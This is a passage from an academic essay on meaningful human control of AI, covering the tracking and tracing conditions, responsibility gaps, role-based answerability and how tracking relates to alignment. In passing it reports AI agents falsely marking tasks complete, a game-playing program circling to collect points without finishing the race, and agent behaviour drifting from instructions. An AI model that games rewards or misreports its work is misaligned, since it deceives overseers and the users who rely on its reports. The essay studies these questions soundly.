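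He argues that the tracking condition has to concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. For Fischer and Ravizza, a drug addict lacks guidance control over taking the drug. Yet she acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop, such as having a better life and more friends. If meaningful human control is plausible because of this theory of responsibility, it should use normative reasons too.

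The example is clearest when the addict has no wish to stop and all her motives favor taking the drug, because the many addicts who want to stop also fail to act on a motive of their own. Harry Frankfurt thought that such a willing addict could still be responsible for taking the drug, so a reader who agrees with him may not accept Veluwenkamp's argument. Some philosophers also hold that all normative reasons depend on a person's motives. Veluwenkamp answers that many of them mean the motives a person would have under ideal conditions, in which case a system should still not track her actual motives.

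Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a practical objection to tracking only normative reasons. A car that did so might not obey an owner who wanted to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, and few people would complain. But suppose a gambling addict asks the car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong reasons not to go, yet it seems wrong for a car to decide that. The moral boundary that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for a system's domain could help, because designers could exclude the passenger's choice of destination from what the car evaluates.

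The normative reading can also accommodate the gambler without such a boundary. An adult's request to go somewhere is itself a reason to take him there, because people are generally entitled to run their own lives. The request counts for much less when he wants to destroy someone else's property. On this view, the car should respond to people's wishes because, and to the extent that, there is good reason to respect them.

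Whether the commander's weapon meets the tracking condition depends on which kind of reasons the condition concerns. If it concerns motivating reasons, her weapon may pass, and control is then no safeguard against evil controllers. If it concerns normative reasons, a weapon that cannot spare civilians fails regardless of what she wants. The normative condition is stricter, much as value alignment requires more of a machine than intent alignment does, and a system that met it would give some protection against people like her.

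### If the reasons are everyone's

The normative reading creates a new problem, because facts do not belong to anyone in the way that beliefs and desires do. Veluwenkamp turns this into an argument with three premises:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in settling who is responsible.
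3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

He concludes that the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral. A reason is agent-relative if stating it fully requires referring to the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. If you should visit your mother because she is *your* mother, the reason is agent-relative. If you should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and you would have just as strong a reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Some philosophers think that each of us also has an agent-relative reason not to steal, even if our own theft would prevent several others. A classical utilitarian thinks that everyone has the same reason, to bring about as much happiness as possible.

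Veluwenkamp supports premise 1 by recalling that people wanted meaningful human control to prevent responsibility gaps. He adds that it is not enough for someone to be responsible if nobody can find out who. Suppose a weapon always chose the option with the fewest casualties. That may be a noble aim, but if the weapon killed someone unjustly, the aim would not help anyone work out who should answer for the death.

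He bases premise 2 on what supporters of the theory have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying who holds the reasons helps to determine who is in control. Another group, writing about lorries that drive in convoy, made the drivers' responsibility depend on how far the vehicle responds to their intentions. The idea is attractive because it could connect a person to an action even when she did not directly cause it.

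Premise 3 follows from the nature of agent-neutral reasons. To find out who is responsible for what a self-driving car does, one would ask whether the car was tracking its operator's reasons or its designer's. But if the reasons are agent-neutral, every reason the operator has is also a reason the designer has, so neither has a separate set of reasons.

A utilitarian might object that people differ in what they can do. Everyone has the same reason to stop a runaway car, but perhaps only the operator can reach the brake. Her ability to act does single her out, but one could discover that ability without asking whose reasons the car tracked. So the objection does not refute premise 3.

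The problem is wider than the conclusion suggests. Someone can accept that parents and friends have special, agent-relative reasons and still think that everybody has the same reason not to run over a pedestrian. People most want to find a responsible person after a serious accident. Such accidents usually involve shared reasons like this one, so tracking would be least able to identify a responsible person in these cases.

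Veluwenkamp offers supporters of the theory three possible replies. They could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject classical utilitarianism and many related views, which is a lot to give up for a design guideline. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone because they are states of someone's mind. They could then no longer appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, and would have to justify the tracking condition another way. Or they could give up premise 2. The tracking condition would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and the tracing condition alone would determine who is responsible.

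He prefers to give up premise 2, which also deals with the commander fairly well. Her weapon fails the tracking condition but meets the tracing condition, because she understood the weapon and knew that she would have to answer for it. However, if meaningful human control requires both conditions, she is responsible for a weapon that was not under such control. The theory would then have to allow that people can be responsible without meaningful human control.

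### Reasons that come with a role

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to keep both normative reasons and premise 2. They agree that a system should track normative reasons, but argue that many of these belong to a particular person because of her roles. A supervisor has a reason to make time for her students that a stranger lacks. She did not choose this obligation separately, and she has it whether or not she feels like fulfilling it.

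Their main example is an AI agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines low-priority requests, dozens of times an hour. Each refusal may be easy to justify, because the slot was taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the people it turns away are students. The agent has responded well to her near reasons but failed to track a distant one, her commitment to mentoring. That commitment is a normative reason, and it is hers because she supervises the students.

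Baum and colleagues accept that such reasons may ultimately rest on agent-neutral ones. For example, everybody may have reason to want researchers to keep unpublished work confidential. But the agent has to respect confidentiality on this leader's behalf because she belongs to an institution that requires it. They conclude that the reasons the agent tracks are agent-relative, and that tracking can therefore help to show who is responsible.

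The idea also explains the case of the unlawful commander better than an appeal to her own motives does. An officer's role includes a duty to obey the laws of war. Her weapon does not track that duty, so it fails the tracking condition, but she still has the duty and is therefore the person who has to answer for the attack.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their reply limits the theory to cases where a person with a suitable role has delegated a task to the system. The theory may be of little use when someone releases an AI agent onto the internet as an experiment and nobody has a recognised duty to look after it. Responsibility gaps seem especially likely in such cases.

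Roles can also conflict. The group leader might owe a student an urgent meeting on the day she owes her funder a report. She might have a stricter personal standard of confidentiality than her institution, and somebody has to decide which one the agent should follow. Baum and colleagues accept that careful people in the same role could give different instructions, so the role alone does not determine what the system should track.

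It is also unclear how much this reply depends on tracking. Suppose the group leader resigns and a colleague takes over her post, her students and her AI agent. The agent may go on protecting supervision time exactly as before, so that its behaviour covaries with the same reasons, but a different person is now responsible for it. This suggests that the role identifies the responsible person and that tracking shows whether the system is doing what the role requires. If so, the reply is closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred solution than it first appears, with roles helping the tracing condition to identify the responsible person.

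### When reasons do not settle the choice

Even if people agree on whose reasons count and that these should be normative, the reasons may not support any one action above the others. Kozlovski, who regards tracking as a form of the alignment problem, thinks this happens often and that the theory does not provide for it.

He takes an example from Raz, in which a person has to choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. There are good reasons for each, and neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. Philosophers often test whether options are equal by imagining a small improvement to one of them. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. But someone torn between the two would probably still be torn after hearing about the salary. Raz calls options *incommensurate* when neither is better and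 they are not equal.

Kozlovski distinguishes this from *incommensurability*, by which he means the lack of a common unit of measurement. Justice, for example, has no unit, but people can still see that an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is less just than one with fair quotas. So the lack of a unit does not always prevent a comparison, but when a choice is close, it can mean that no calculation will settle it.

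Some of these choices are serious, such as a patient's choice between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain. An officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski thinks it would be absurd to give each consideration an exact weight and compute the best response. The officer could have all the relevant information and still face several defensible options.

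The tracking equation *f(r, m(w)) = A(r, w)* assumes that the reasons and facts pick out one action. If they do not, *A(r, w)* has to be a set of acceptable actions, and the system tracks the reasons when it chooses an action from the set and switches if that action stops being acceptable. The equation then does not specify how the system should choose within the set.

Neither proposal above answers this. The reasons for law and for the clarinet are all normative, so restricting a system to normative reasons does not help. The scale of near and distant reasons would produce an answer if each reason had a numerical score, but Kozlovski objects that assigning scores would mean inventing a common unit where there may be none. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also use the scale to show how closely a reason influences behaviour, not how much it matters. When two patients need the same organ, for example,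 their claims may lie at the same distance from the decision.

Kozlovski describes several things a system could do in such a case and leaves it to future research to choose between them:

- It could flag the case and hand it to a human.
- It could make no recommendation, although this would severely limit its usefulness if such cases are common.
- Its designers could replace a vague standard with a precise one, for instance by stipulating that "greater need" means a shorter life expectancy without the organ. Philosophers call this precisification. The choice is arbitrary, because other precise meanings would have been just as legitimate.
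- A person could commit herself to one of the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such a commitment creates a new reason, so that by committing herself to music a person can make it the right career for her.

Of these, commitment fits the tracking condition best because it gives the system a human reason to follow, but a human has to make the commitment. If the machine picked an option itself, the choice between the acceptable actions would not depend on anyone's reasons. So when there is time, the system should show the options to a person with the authority to decide. When there isn't, as in combat, that person has to decide beforehand how the system should resolve such cases, and she needs to know about any stipulations its designers have made.

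A hidden default can do harm even if each choice is defensible. Suppose a hospital's system always prefers the younger of two patients when their claims do not settle who should be treated first. A doctor could justify that choice in any one case, but over a thousand cases it would amount to a policy of favouring the young that nobody had adopted.

The system also has to recognise when the reasons leave a choice open. A program might rate two patients about equally only because it lacks a blood test result that would decide between them. The doctor should then order the test before she treats the choice as hers to make.

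## What the tracing condition adds

A doctor who makes that choice has to know what the program can assess, and she has to realise that the patients may hold her to account. The tracing condition requires someone to be in this position. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the people who design, program, operate or deploy a system must include at least one person who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
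- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly react to her morally, for example by blaming her, because of those effects and her role.

The same person must meet both the understanding and accountability parts of the tracing condition. If nobody does, the system is not under meaningful human control, however well it responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a brainwashed person, who responds to reasons that are not her own.

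### Responsibility that begins earlier

The word "tracing" comes from the philosophy of responsibility, where the standard example is a drunk driver. By the time he causes an accident, he may be too drunk to respond to reasons. But he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the accident would trace back to that person instead.

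Philosophers disagree about how much a person must have foreseen at the earlier time. Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, argued that many apparent cases of tracing violate the requirement that responsible people know what they are doing. In one of his examples, a manager named Jeff is needlessly rude when he lays people off. Jeff became rude because at 15 he decided to imitate some inconsiderate but popular boys, and he could not have foreseen these layoffs then. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, replied that Jeff need only have foreseen the kind of outcome, not the particular one. At 15 he could have foreseen that he would treat people badly.

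Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to cases with several people and a machine. Their example is a collision-avoidance system, which steers an aircraft away from another that comes dangerously close. In a split-second emergency the pilot normally defers to it, though she may override it, for instance when the other pilot is obviously overriding his. Because she has no time to examine the system then, she has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that her equipment will let her do what she ought to do. If she could have done so and did not, she may be responsible for a collision she could no longer prevent.

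However, a pilot cannot inspect everything and has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did careless work, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers also have a duty to build the system so that pilots can check it without undue difficulty.

### When nobody meets both parts

The tracing condition can also fail when the people who understand a system are not the ones who accept responsibility for it. Suppose the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that military commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training and overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends to misuse it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, since no single person meets the tracing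 condition.

Let *U(x)* mean that person *x* understands the system, and *R(x)* that *x* sees that she may have to answer for it. The condition requires

*∃x [U(x) ∧ R(x)]*,

which means that some one person has both properties. The case above satisfies only the weaker formula *∃x U(x) ∧ ∃y R(y)*, in which the two properties may belong to different people. The difference matters in practice. If the weapon tends to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk, the programmers know this but see no need to act on it, while a commander who would act on it does not know.

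The verdict is open to doubt, because the definition also counts people who are merely "in the position to understand". The programmers could surely work out that a victim's family might blame them. If that were enough, they would meet both parts of the definition and there would be no gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore seem to need actual awareness, at least of accountability. Elsewhere they say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own. They also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to identify someone to blame afterwards. Being able to understand does not help prevent an accident if nobody uses that ability.

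People's sense of responsibility depends partly on how others arrange their work. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These feelings do not show who would have prevented a crash, but they suggest that an army cannot satisfy the accountability part just by writing "responsible" into an operator's job description.

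### How much understanding is enough

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that battle, whether the staff could switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently judge all this just because official procedures require it.

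Large learned models make the task harder because they are opaque, meaning nobody can reliably see how they get from an input to an output. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two forms of opacity. A model is opaque in practice if it has too many connections for anyone to examine, or if its developers retrain it before anyone can finish reviewing the previous version. It is opaque in principle if nobody could understand it even with unlimited time, for instance because its inner layers have no meaning that humans can identify. They think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

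The 2018 definition of tracing mentions only a system's capabilities and effects, and people can know these without knowing the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. If tracing required someone to understand a system's inner workings, almost every large model would fail. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adopts a standard of this kind for research, requiring that at least one scientist be able to trace how a method works or unfolds, by the standards of her discipline. This may suit science, where researchers often want to know why a result holds.

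At the other extreme, *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can be blamed if it kills the wrong person, because she chose to activate it and could foresee that a machine acting on its own might make errors. That may be enough for some blame, but anyone could know as much about any machine. If it were enough for tracing, even the overconfident commanders would pass, since they would presumably admit that their weapon can make errors. As in the dispute about Jeff, if foreseeing the kind of outcome is enough, much depends on how broadly one describes the kind.

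Wood and Rebera take an intermediate position, arguing that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do, together with good character and practical judgment. In their example, an object-recognition program wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A security officer checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon beyond radio range, nobody can correct the error. Wood and Rebera point out that users who do not know what mistakes are possible may also be unable to restrict the weapon's use in advance. People therefore need to know more beforehand when they are less able to intervene later.

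A reasonable standard is that a commander should know enough about her weapon to adjust how she uses it. If she knows that it mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles at dusk, she can wait until morning, even if she doesn't know why it makes this mistake. If she knows only that it may err, she can only choose whether to use it at all. She also needs to know the limits of her knowledge. If she knows that nobody has tested the weapon in cities, she can keep it out of them.

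An explanation of the mechanism is still useful for cases that tests haven't covered. Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow can predict its mistakes on untested photos. But how much understanding a person needs depends on the use. She might understand a model well enough to let it sort her email but not nearly well enough to let it choose targets. She can also lose that understanding when the developer updates the model.

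This standard also fits what other people can fairly demand of her. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) holds that people ask for a degree of justification rather than full transparency, and that users of an AI system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it. A doctor who cannot explain why a program marked a scan as suspicious can still explain why she ordered a biopsy, if she knows how often the program is right about similar patients.

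### Whether the real problem is risk

Tracing has more than one purpose, because responsibility can fail in several ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish these:

- **Culpability:** a self-driving car causes an avoidable crash, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** a doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
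- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation of a government decision because a private company built the system behind it.
- **Active responsibility:** engineers look only at technical benefits and do not see preventing harm as part of their job.

One worry is that people who regularly have good excuses will have less incentive to prevent harm, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

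Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They set out their reasoning most fully in a later paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), *Artificial agents*. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine does something for which blame is fitting, although nobody can blame any human for it. They then argue:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
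2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

The machine is not a moral agent that anyone could blame, so the conclusion contradicts Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's definition of the gap, and they infer that the concept is incoherent. The argument is valid but depends on that definition. Someone who means only that a machine has caused harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible does not have to claim that blame is fitting. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp accept that such harms occur but regard them as blameless accidents, like one caused by a careful driver with the sun in her eyes. They think blame seems to be missing because people imagine a human adult doing what the machine did, when a young child would be a better comparison.

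In other cases, they argue, people overlook indirect blame, which may lie with a designer, manufacturer or regulator far from the accident. With the programmers and commanders, one would ask who sent the commanders out without proper training and why nobody passed on the warnings.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think the real fault in a dangerous machine is a *control gap*, in which its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. A machine has this gap when it poses a morally unacceptable risk. The gap can exist before anyone gets hurt, and the people who build and regulate the machine have a duty to close it. The acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for humans, because people forgive some natural human failings.

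On this theory, there are four ways to close a control gap: establish meaningful human control, make the machine a genuine moral agent, add safety barriers, or restrict where the machine operates. A drone that flies only over open sea might pose an acceptable risk even if its operator understands little about it. But somebody has to establish that the sea is empty and that the drone stays over it. That person needs to understand what the drone can do and accept a duty to prevent harm, which is close to what the tracing condition requires. So the theory gives a good reason not to insist that the operator meet the condition, but a weaker reason to drop it altogether.

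In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) now divides the concept into two instead of simply rejecting it. In an *epistemic responsibility gap*, it is hard to identify who is to blame. In a *control misalignment*, control is wrongly distributed. If a weapon's records are too poor to show which contractor removed a warning, the gap is epistemic, and better records would help. The case of the programmers and commanders is a control misalignment, because the people who decide when to fire are not the ones who know the weapon's limits. Even perfect records would not correct that before the first mistake.

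### Answering for a machine without being at fault

Suppose the research-group leader has given her AI agent sensible instructions and inspects its work regularly, but the agent still exposes a colleague's confidential draft through an interaction nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that she has to answer for the leak even though she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability", borrowing "strict" from law, where a person can be responsible for some offences without intention, recklessness or negligence.

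Answering means giving reasons, which is different from accepting blame. The leader might justify what happened by showing that her instructions were adequate. Or she might offer an excuse by admitting that they had a flaw she could not reasonably have noticed. She is open to blame only if she can do neither. Her colleague is entitled to an answer even if the leader cannot reconstruct why the agent did what it did. Whether she owes compensation is a separate question.

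The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, which nobody has when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The leader could not have foreseen this leak, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general, and the reasons for those precautions are the same as the reasons against the leak. Her responsibility traces back to an earlier time, as the drunk driver's does, but she used her opportunity well.

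If the agent disregarded reasonable instructions because of a defect in its design, the provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues do not think this reduces the leader's responsibility, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided. They expect too many people to be answerable rather than too few.

Baum and colleagues' proposal does more to ensure that someone is accountable for the agent than that this person understands it. A university could appoint someone who knows nothing about the agent to answer for it, and she might only be able to say that it had worked well before. Baum and colleagues reply that token oversight does not fulfil her duty, and that nobody should deploy an agent that cannot be properly overseen. She must therefore understand the agent before starting to use it, when she can still decide against it.

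### Tracing without tracking, and tracking without tracing

The tracing condition does not require a machine to behave well. A commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack meets it even if her weapon fails to track normative reasons.

Suppose a hospital still uses a triage program whose makers went out of business long ago. It ranks patients as good doctors would, and would change its rankings whenever the medical facts gave reason to. But nobody knows what the program can do, and the staff follow its rankings without thinking that anyone is responsible for them. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though the program responds well to reasons.

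The 2018 wording complicates this second case because it requires evidence of responsiveness. Nobody has that evidence for this program, so it fails the tracking condition as well. If an auditor tested the program thoroughly and showed that it ranks patients well, she would understand its capabilities. It would then fail the tracing condition only if neither she nor anyone else who understood it saw that they might have to answer for it. So under the original wording, the tracing condition mainly adds the requirement that someone who understands the system be accountable for it. It adds more if tracking does not require evidence.

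### Capabilities and dispositions

The understanding part refers to a system's capabilities, or what it can do. A disposition is what it would do in given circumstances. The difference hardly matters for a hammer, which does nothing until someone swings it, but an AI agent chooses among the many things it can do. Its owner may know that it can delete files without knowing when it would. Baum and colleagues warn that an agent's dispositions may diverge from its instructions. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which testers found agents reporting a task as complete when it was not. Someone who knew only that these agents could do the task would have misunderstood them.

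Read literally, the definition does not require knowing an agent's dispositions. It mentions "possible effects", and someone who knows everything an agent could do also knows the worst that could happen. That may be enough if the worst is harmless. For example, if an agent can draft letters but cannot send them, its owner can read each one before it goes out and need not predict what the agent will write.

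When a machine can do serious harm, a person who knows only its capabilities knows that she is taking a risk but not how large the risk is. If a commander knows that her weapon can hit either a tank or an ambulance, she still needs to know which it would hit, and in what conditions, to decide well whether to launch it. If tracing is to help people prevent harm, it must therefore include knowledge of a machine's dispositions wherever its capabilities and surroundings allow it to do serious harm. This knowledge need not be reassuring. The unlawful commander has it, because she knows that her weapon would kill the civilians.

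## Whether tracking is the same as alignment

Alignment researchers also study dispositions: what a capable machine would do when nobody is directing it, and how to make sure people would be happy with the result. The tracking condition requires a system to behave differently when people's moral reasons are different, so the Delft philosophers and the alignment researchers may be working on the same problem under two names. Whether they are depends on what "alignment" means, and researchers use the word in several ways.

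### Senses of alignment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a narrow definition, called intent alignment, in which a machine is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. His model is a human assistant who does her best for her employer. If she books him a train to the wrong Newcastle, she has made a mistake, but her motives are still good. Teaching her geography would make her a better assistant without making her more aligned. The definition also doesn't require the employer to want the right things.

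It is hard to say what it means for a machine to try to do something. A machine might not be trying to achieve what its developers trained it to achieve, just as many people try not to have children even though natural selection favoured people who had them.

Most other definitions concern what a machine does, whatever it is trying to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out six things with which a machine could be aligned:

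- instructions: it does what the user tells it to do;
- expressed intentions: it does what the user means it to do;
- revealed preferences: it does what the user's behaviour suggests she prefers;
- informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed;
- interests: it does what is objectively best for her;
- values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

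Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, finds a problem with each item on the list in turn. Instructions can be taken too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, and a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A machine that understood intentions would avoid such mistakes, but people can intend foolish or cruel things, and a very fast machine may have to act before anyone has formed an intention. It could learn from people's behaviour instead, but people often choose what harms them. Correcting for ignorance and poor reasoning would help, though Hume thought a rational and fully informed person could still want to hurt somebody. Serving a user's interests has a similar limit, because stealing may be in her interest. Gabriel therefore settles on values. *Position*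 (2024), a later paper on how people and AI should adapt to each other, adopts his list and also takes values as the main goal.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates four types of control with a self-driving car. When a passenger says "Please stop the car!", a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to the next rest stop on the assumption that she needs a toilet. Under delegated control, the car does not wait for a request and stops at a gym on the assumption that a workout would do her good.

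The car that stops on the motorway follows the passenger's instructions, the one that looks for a toilet follows her intentions, and the one that stops at the gym serves her interests. None of Yampolskiy's four cars illustrates alignment with values. A car aligned with values would drive on if, for example, the passenger wanted to stop across the entrance of a fire station because she had quarrelled with someone who works there.

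Yampolskiy uses the example to argue that people cannot have both control and safety. If the passenger is in control, she may give bad orders, and if the car decides for her, she is no longer in control. The tracking condition reduces this conflict, since a car that refuses to block the fire station may be responding to the reasons of the people who made the traffic laws. But the condition doesn't justify stopping at the gym. The passenger may need the exercise, but her right to decide where she goes is also a reason, so a car that tracked all the relevant normative reasons would find her a toilet.

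Each sense of alignment has a nearest counterpart among the readings of the tracking condition:

| Sense of alignment | What the car does | Nearest reading of tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Stops at once on the motorway | Motivating reasons, but only the nearest |
| Expressed intentions; intent alignment | Looks for a toilet | Motivating reasons, near and distant |
| Revealed preferences | Stops where she usually stops | Motivating reasons, inferred from behaviour |
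| Informed preferences | Avoids a café that she does not know is filthy | Motives she would have if rational and informed |
| Interests | Stops at the gym | Normative reasons that concern her own good |
| Values | Refuses to block the fire station | All the relevant normative reasons |

Informed preferences could be classed with either normative or motivating reasons. They belong with normative reasons if those are the motives people would have under ideal conditions, but with motivating reasons if Hume was right that an informed person can want anything at all.

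The match in the last row is also imperfect. Gabriel points out that in practice a machine would have to follow people's beliefs about value. Since people will go on disagreeing, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing among those beliefs. Normative reasons, however, are usually understood as facts. In a society that approved of slavery, a machine aligned with that society's values would return a runaway slave to his owner, while one that tracked normative reasons would not. To keep the comparison fair, "value alignment" here means acting in accordance with what is really right. Engineers can only work from somebody's beliefs about what is right, whether they aim for value alignment in this sense or for a system that tracks normative reasons.

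### The argument that they are one problem

The case for identity has two premises:

1. To track human reasons is to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result.
2. To be aligned is to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the result.
3. So to track human reasons is to be aligned.

Kozlovski comes closest to defending this argument. He supports the first premise with the example of a self-driving car whose passenger wants to be home in time for a football match. The passenger also wants to arrive unhurt, so the car should not take corners at high speed. It should also obey a stop sign that local drivers usually ignore, even if the passenger wouldn't mind ignoring it. The car has to identify all these reasons and decide which matter most. Kozlovski concludes that we can understand tracking as "a form of the 'alignment problem'", which is solved when a system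 can identify, evaluate and respond appropriately to the relevant reasons.

Kozlovski's case is easier to make because both literatures use their main term loosely. He observes that writers on meaningful human control use "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values. Gabriel says much the same about "value" in discussions of alignment. If both terms can stand for nearly anything that people want or ought to want, tracking and alignment will naturally look alike.

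But calling tracking a *form* of the alignment problem is a weaker claim than calling the two identical. Squares are a form of rectangle, but not all rectangles are squares. Kozlovski's wording commits him only to the view that anyone who makes a system track reasons has solved an alignment problem. He also says that tracking is closely connected with holding people responsible for what a system does, which definitions of alignment don't usually mention.

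Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe tracking as the "alignment" of a system with the values, reasons and intentions of the relevant people. Their use of the word is weaker evidence than it seems that tracking is the same as AI alignment, because they also describe tracing as alignment, in that case with people's capacities. If a driver has had too little training to take over from her car, that is a failure of alignment in their sense, but few AI researchers would call it an example of the alignment problem.

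The questions that both fields have failed to settle are better evidence. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents "alignment with what?" as a key question for the field, then raises the question of whether developers should consider only the user or other people as well. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) criticizes research for concentrating on a single operator, although principles for a whole society need some kind of collective agreement. The tracking condition raises the same questions about which kind of reasons a system should track and whose. Two groups of researchers who began with different concerns and failed to settle the same questions may well have the same problem.

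### Guidance control from the other side

In *The Specification Trap*, the alignment researcher Spizzirri (2026) argues that developers cannot secure alignment by writing down or learning a fixed description of human values and then training a machine to conform to it. To explain what this approach is missing, he uses Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the same theory of responsibility that meaningful human control draws on.

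Spizzirri mainly criticises a common training method. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the machine to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Spizzirri contrasts a machine that is sensitive to moral reasons with one that is sensitive to these scores. The two would behave identically in situations like those in training, but differently in others. He compares them to a calculator that adds 1 and 1 to get 2 and a table that lists "2" as the answer to "1+1".

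This resembles the husky classifier, which sorted photos correctly as long as snow and wolves went together. In both cases, the fault lies in what the machine would do if circumstances were different. On this point, alignment and tracking require the same thing, so checking a machine's answers only in familiar cases would not show that it meets either condition.

Spizzirri differs from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven over what has to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's theory to the whole system and require a person to own what it does. Spizzirri applies the theory to the machine, which should respond to moral reasons through its own mechanisms. If a machine really met both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, their theory would give us some reason to hold the machine responsible, whereas meaningful human control is supposed to keep people responsible.

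Spizzirri also requires more than the tracking condition does. A simple machine could follow a table large enough to list the right action for every situation it might meet. Its behaviour would then covary perfectly with the relevant reasons and facts, which would satisfy the tracking condition within a narrow domain. Spizzirri would still deny that the machine was responding to reasons, because of how it works inside, though he admits that he has no test to distinguish real responsiveness from a good imitation. He also thinks that a fixed description of values is often adequate for what he calls tool systems, which have limited tasks and human oversight. Most of the systems that writers on meaningful human control discuss, such as cars and triage programs, are at least partly tool systems.

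### Where the argument goes wrong

The argument that tracking is the same as alignment uses "relevant reasons" in both premises but leaves out what is supposed to respond to those reasons. In the first premise it is the whole system, and in the second it is the machine. As long as the system and the machine are different things, "the system tracks human reasons" and "the machine is aligned" are different claims, however we define tracking and alignment.

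The difference has practical effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot safely deal with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it had its own lane. The road planners knew the reasons for keeping cyclists away from such a car and acted on them when they built the lane. Their work brings the system closer to tracking, but the car is unchanged and still cannot identify or weigh any reason involving cyclists.

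A second difference appears when we make alignment precise. Yampolskiy quotes a formal definition by Gordon Worley. Let *X* be a set of options, and let *U_H* and *U_A* be functions that give each option a number, which is higher the more the human *H* or the machine *A* prefers it. The machine is aligned with the human over *X* if, for all options *x* and *y* in *X*,

*U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y)* implies *U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)*.

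Under this definition, a machine is aligned with a human if it ranks *y* at least as high as *x* whenever the human does. A machine that was indifferent between all options would therefore be aligned with everybody, since it would assign every option the same number, even though it would have no reason to do anything for anyone.

Worley's definition compares the human's and the machine's rankings as they are now, and does not require the machine's ranking to change when the human's does. Suppose a commander wants to hold a bridge, and her engineers have built a weapon that ranks holding it highest, so the two rankings match. Then her government agrees to a ceasefire, and she now wants no one near the bridge to be harmed, but the weapon goes on defending it. Under Worley's definition, the weapon was aligned with her until her wishes changed. It never tracked her reasons, because no change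 in what she wanted could have altered what it did.

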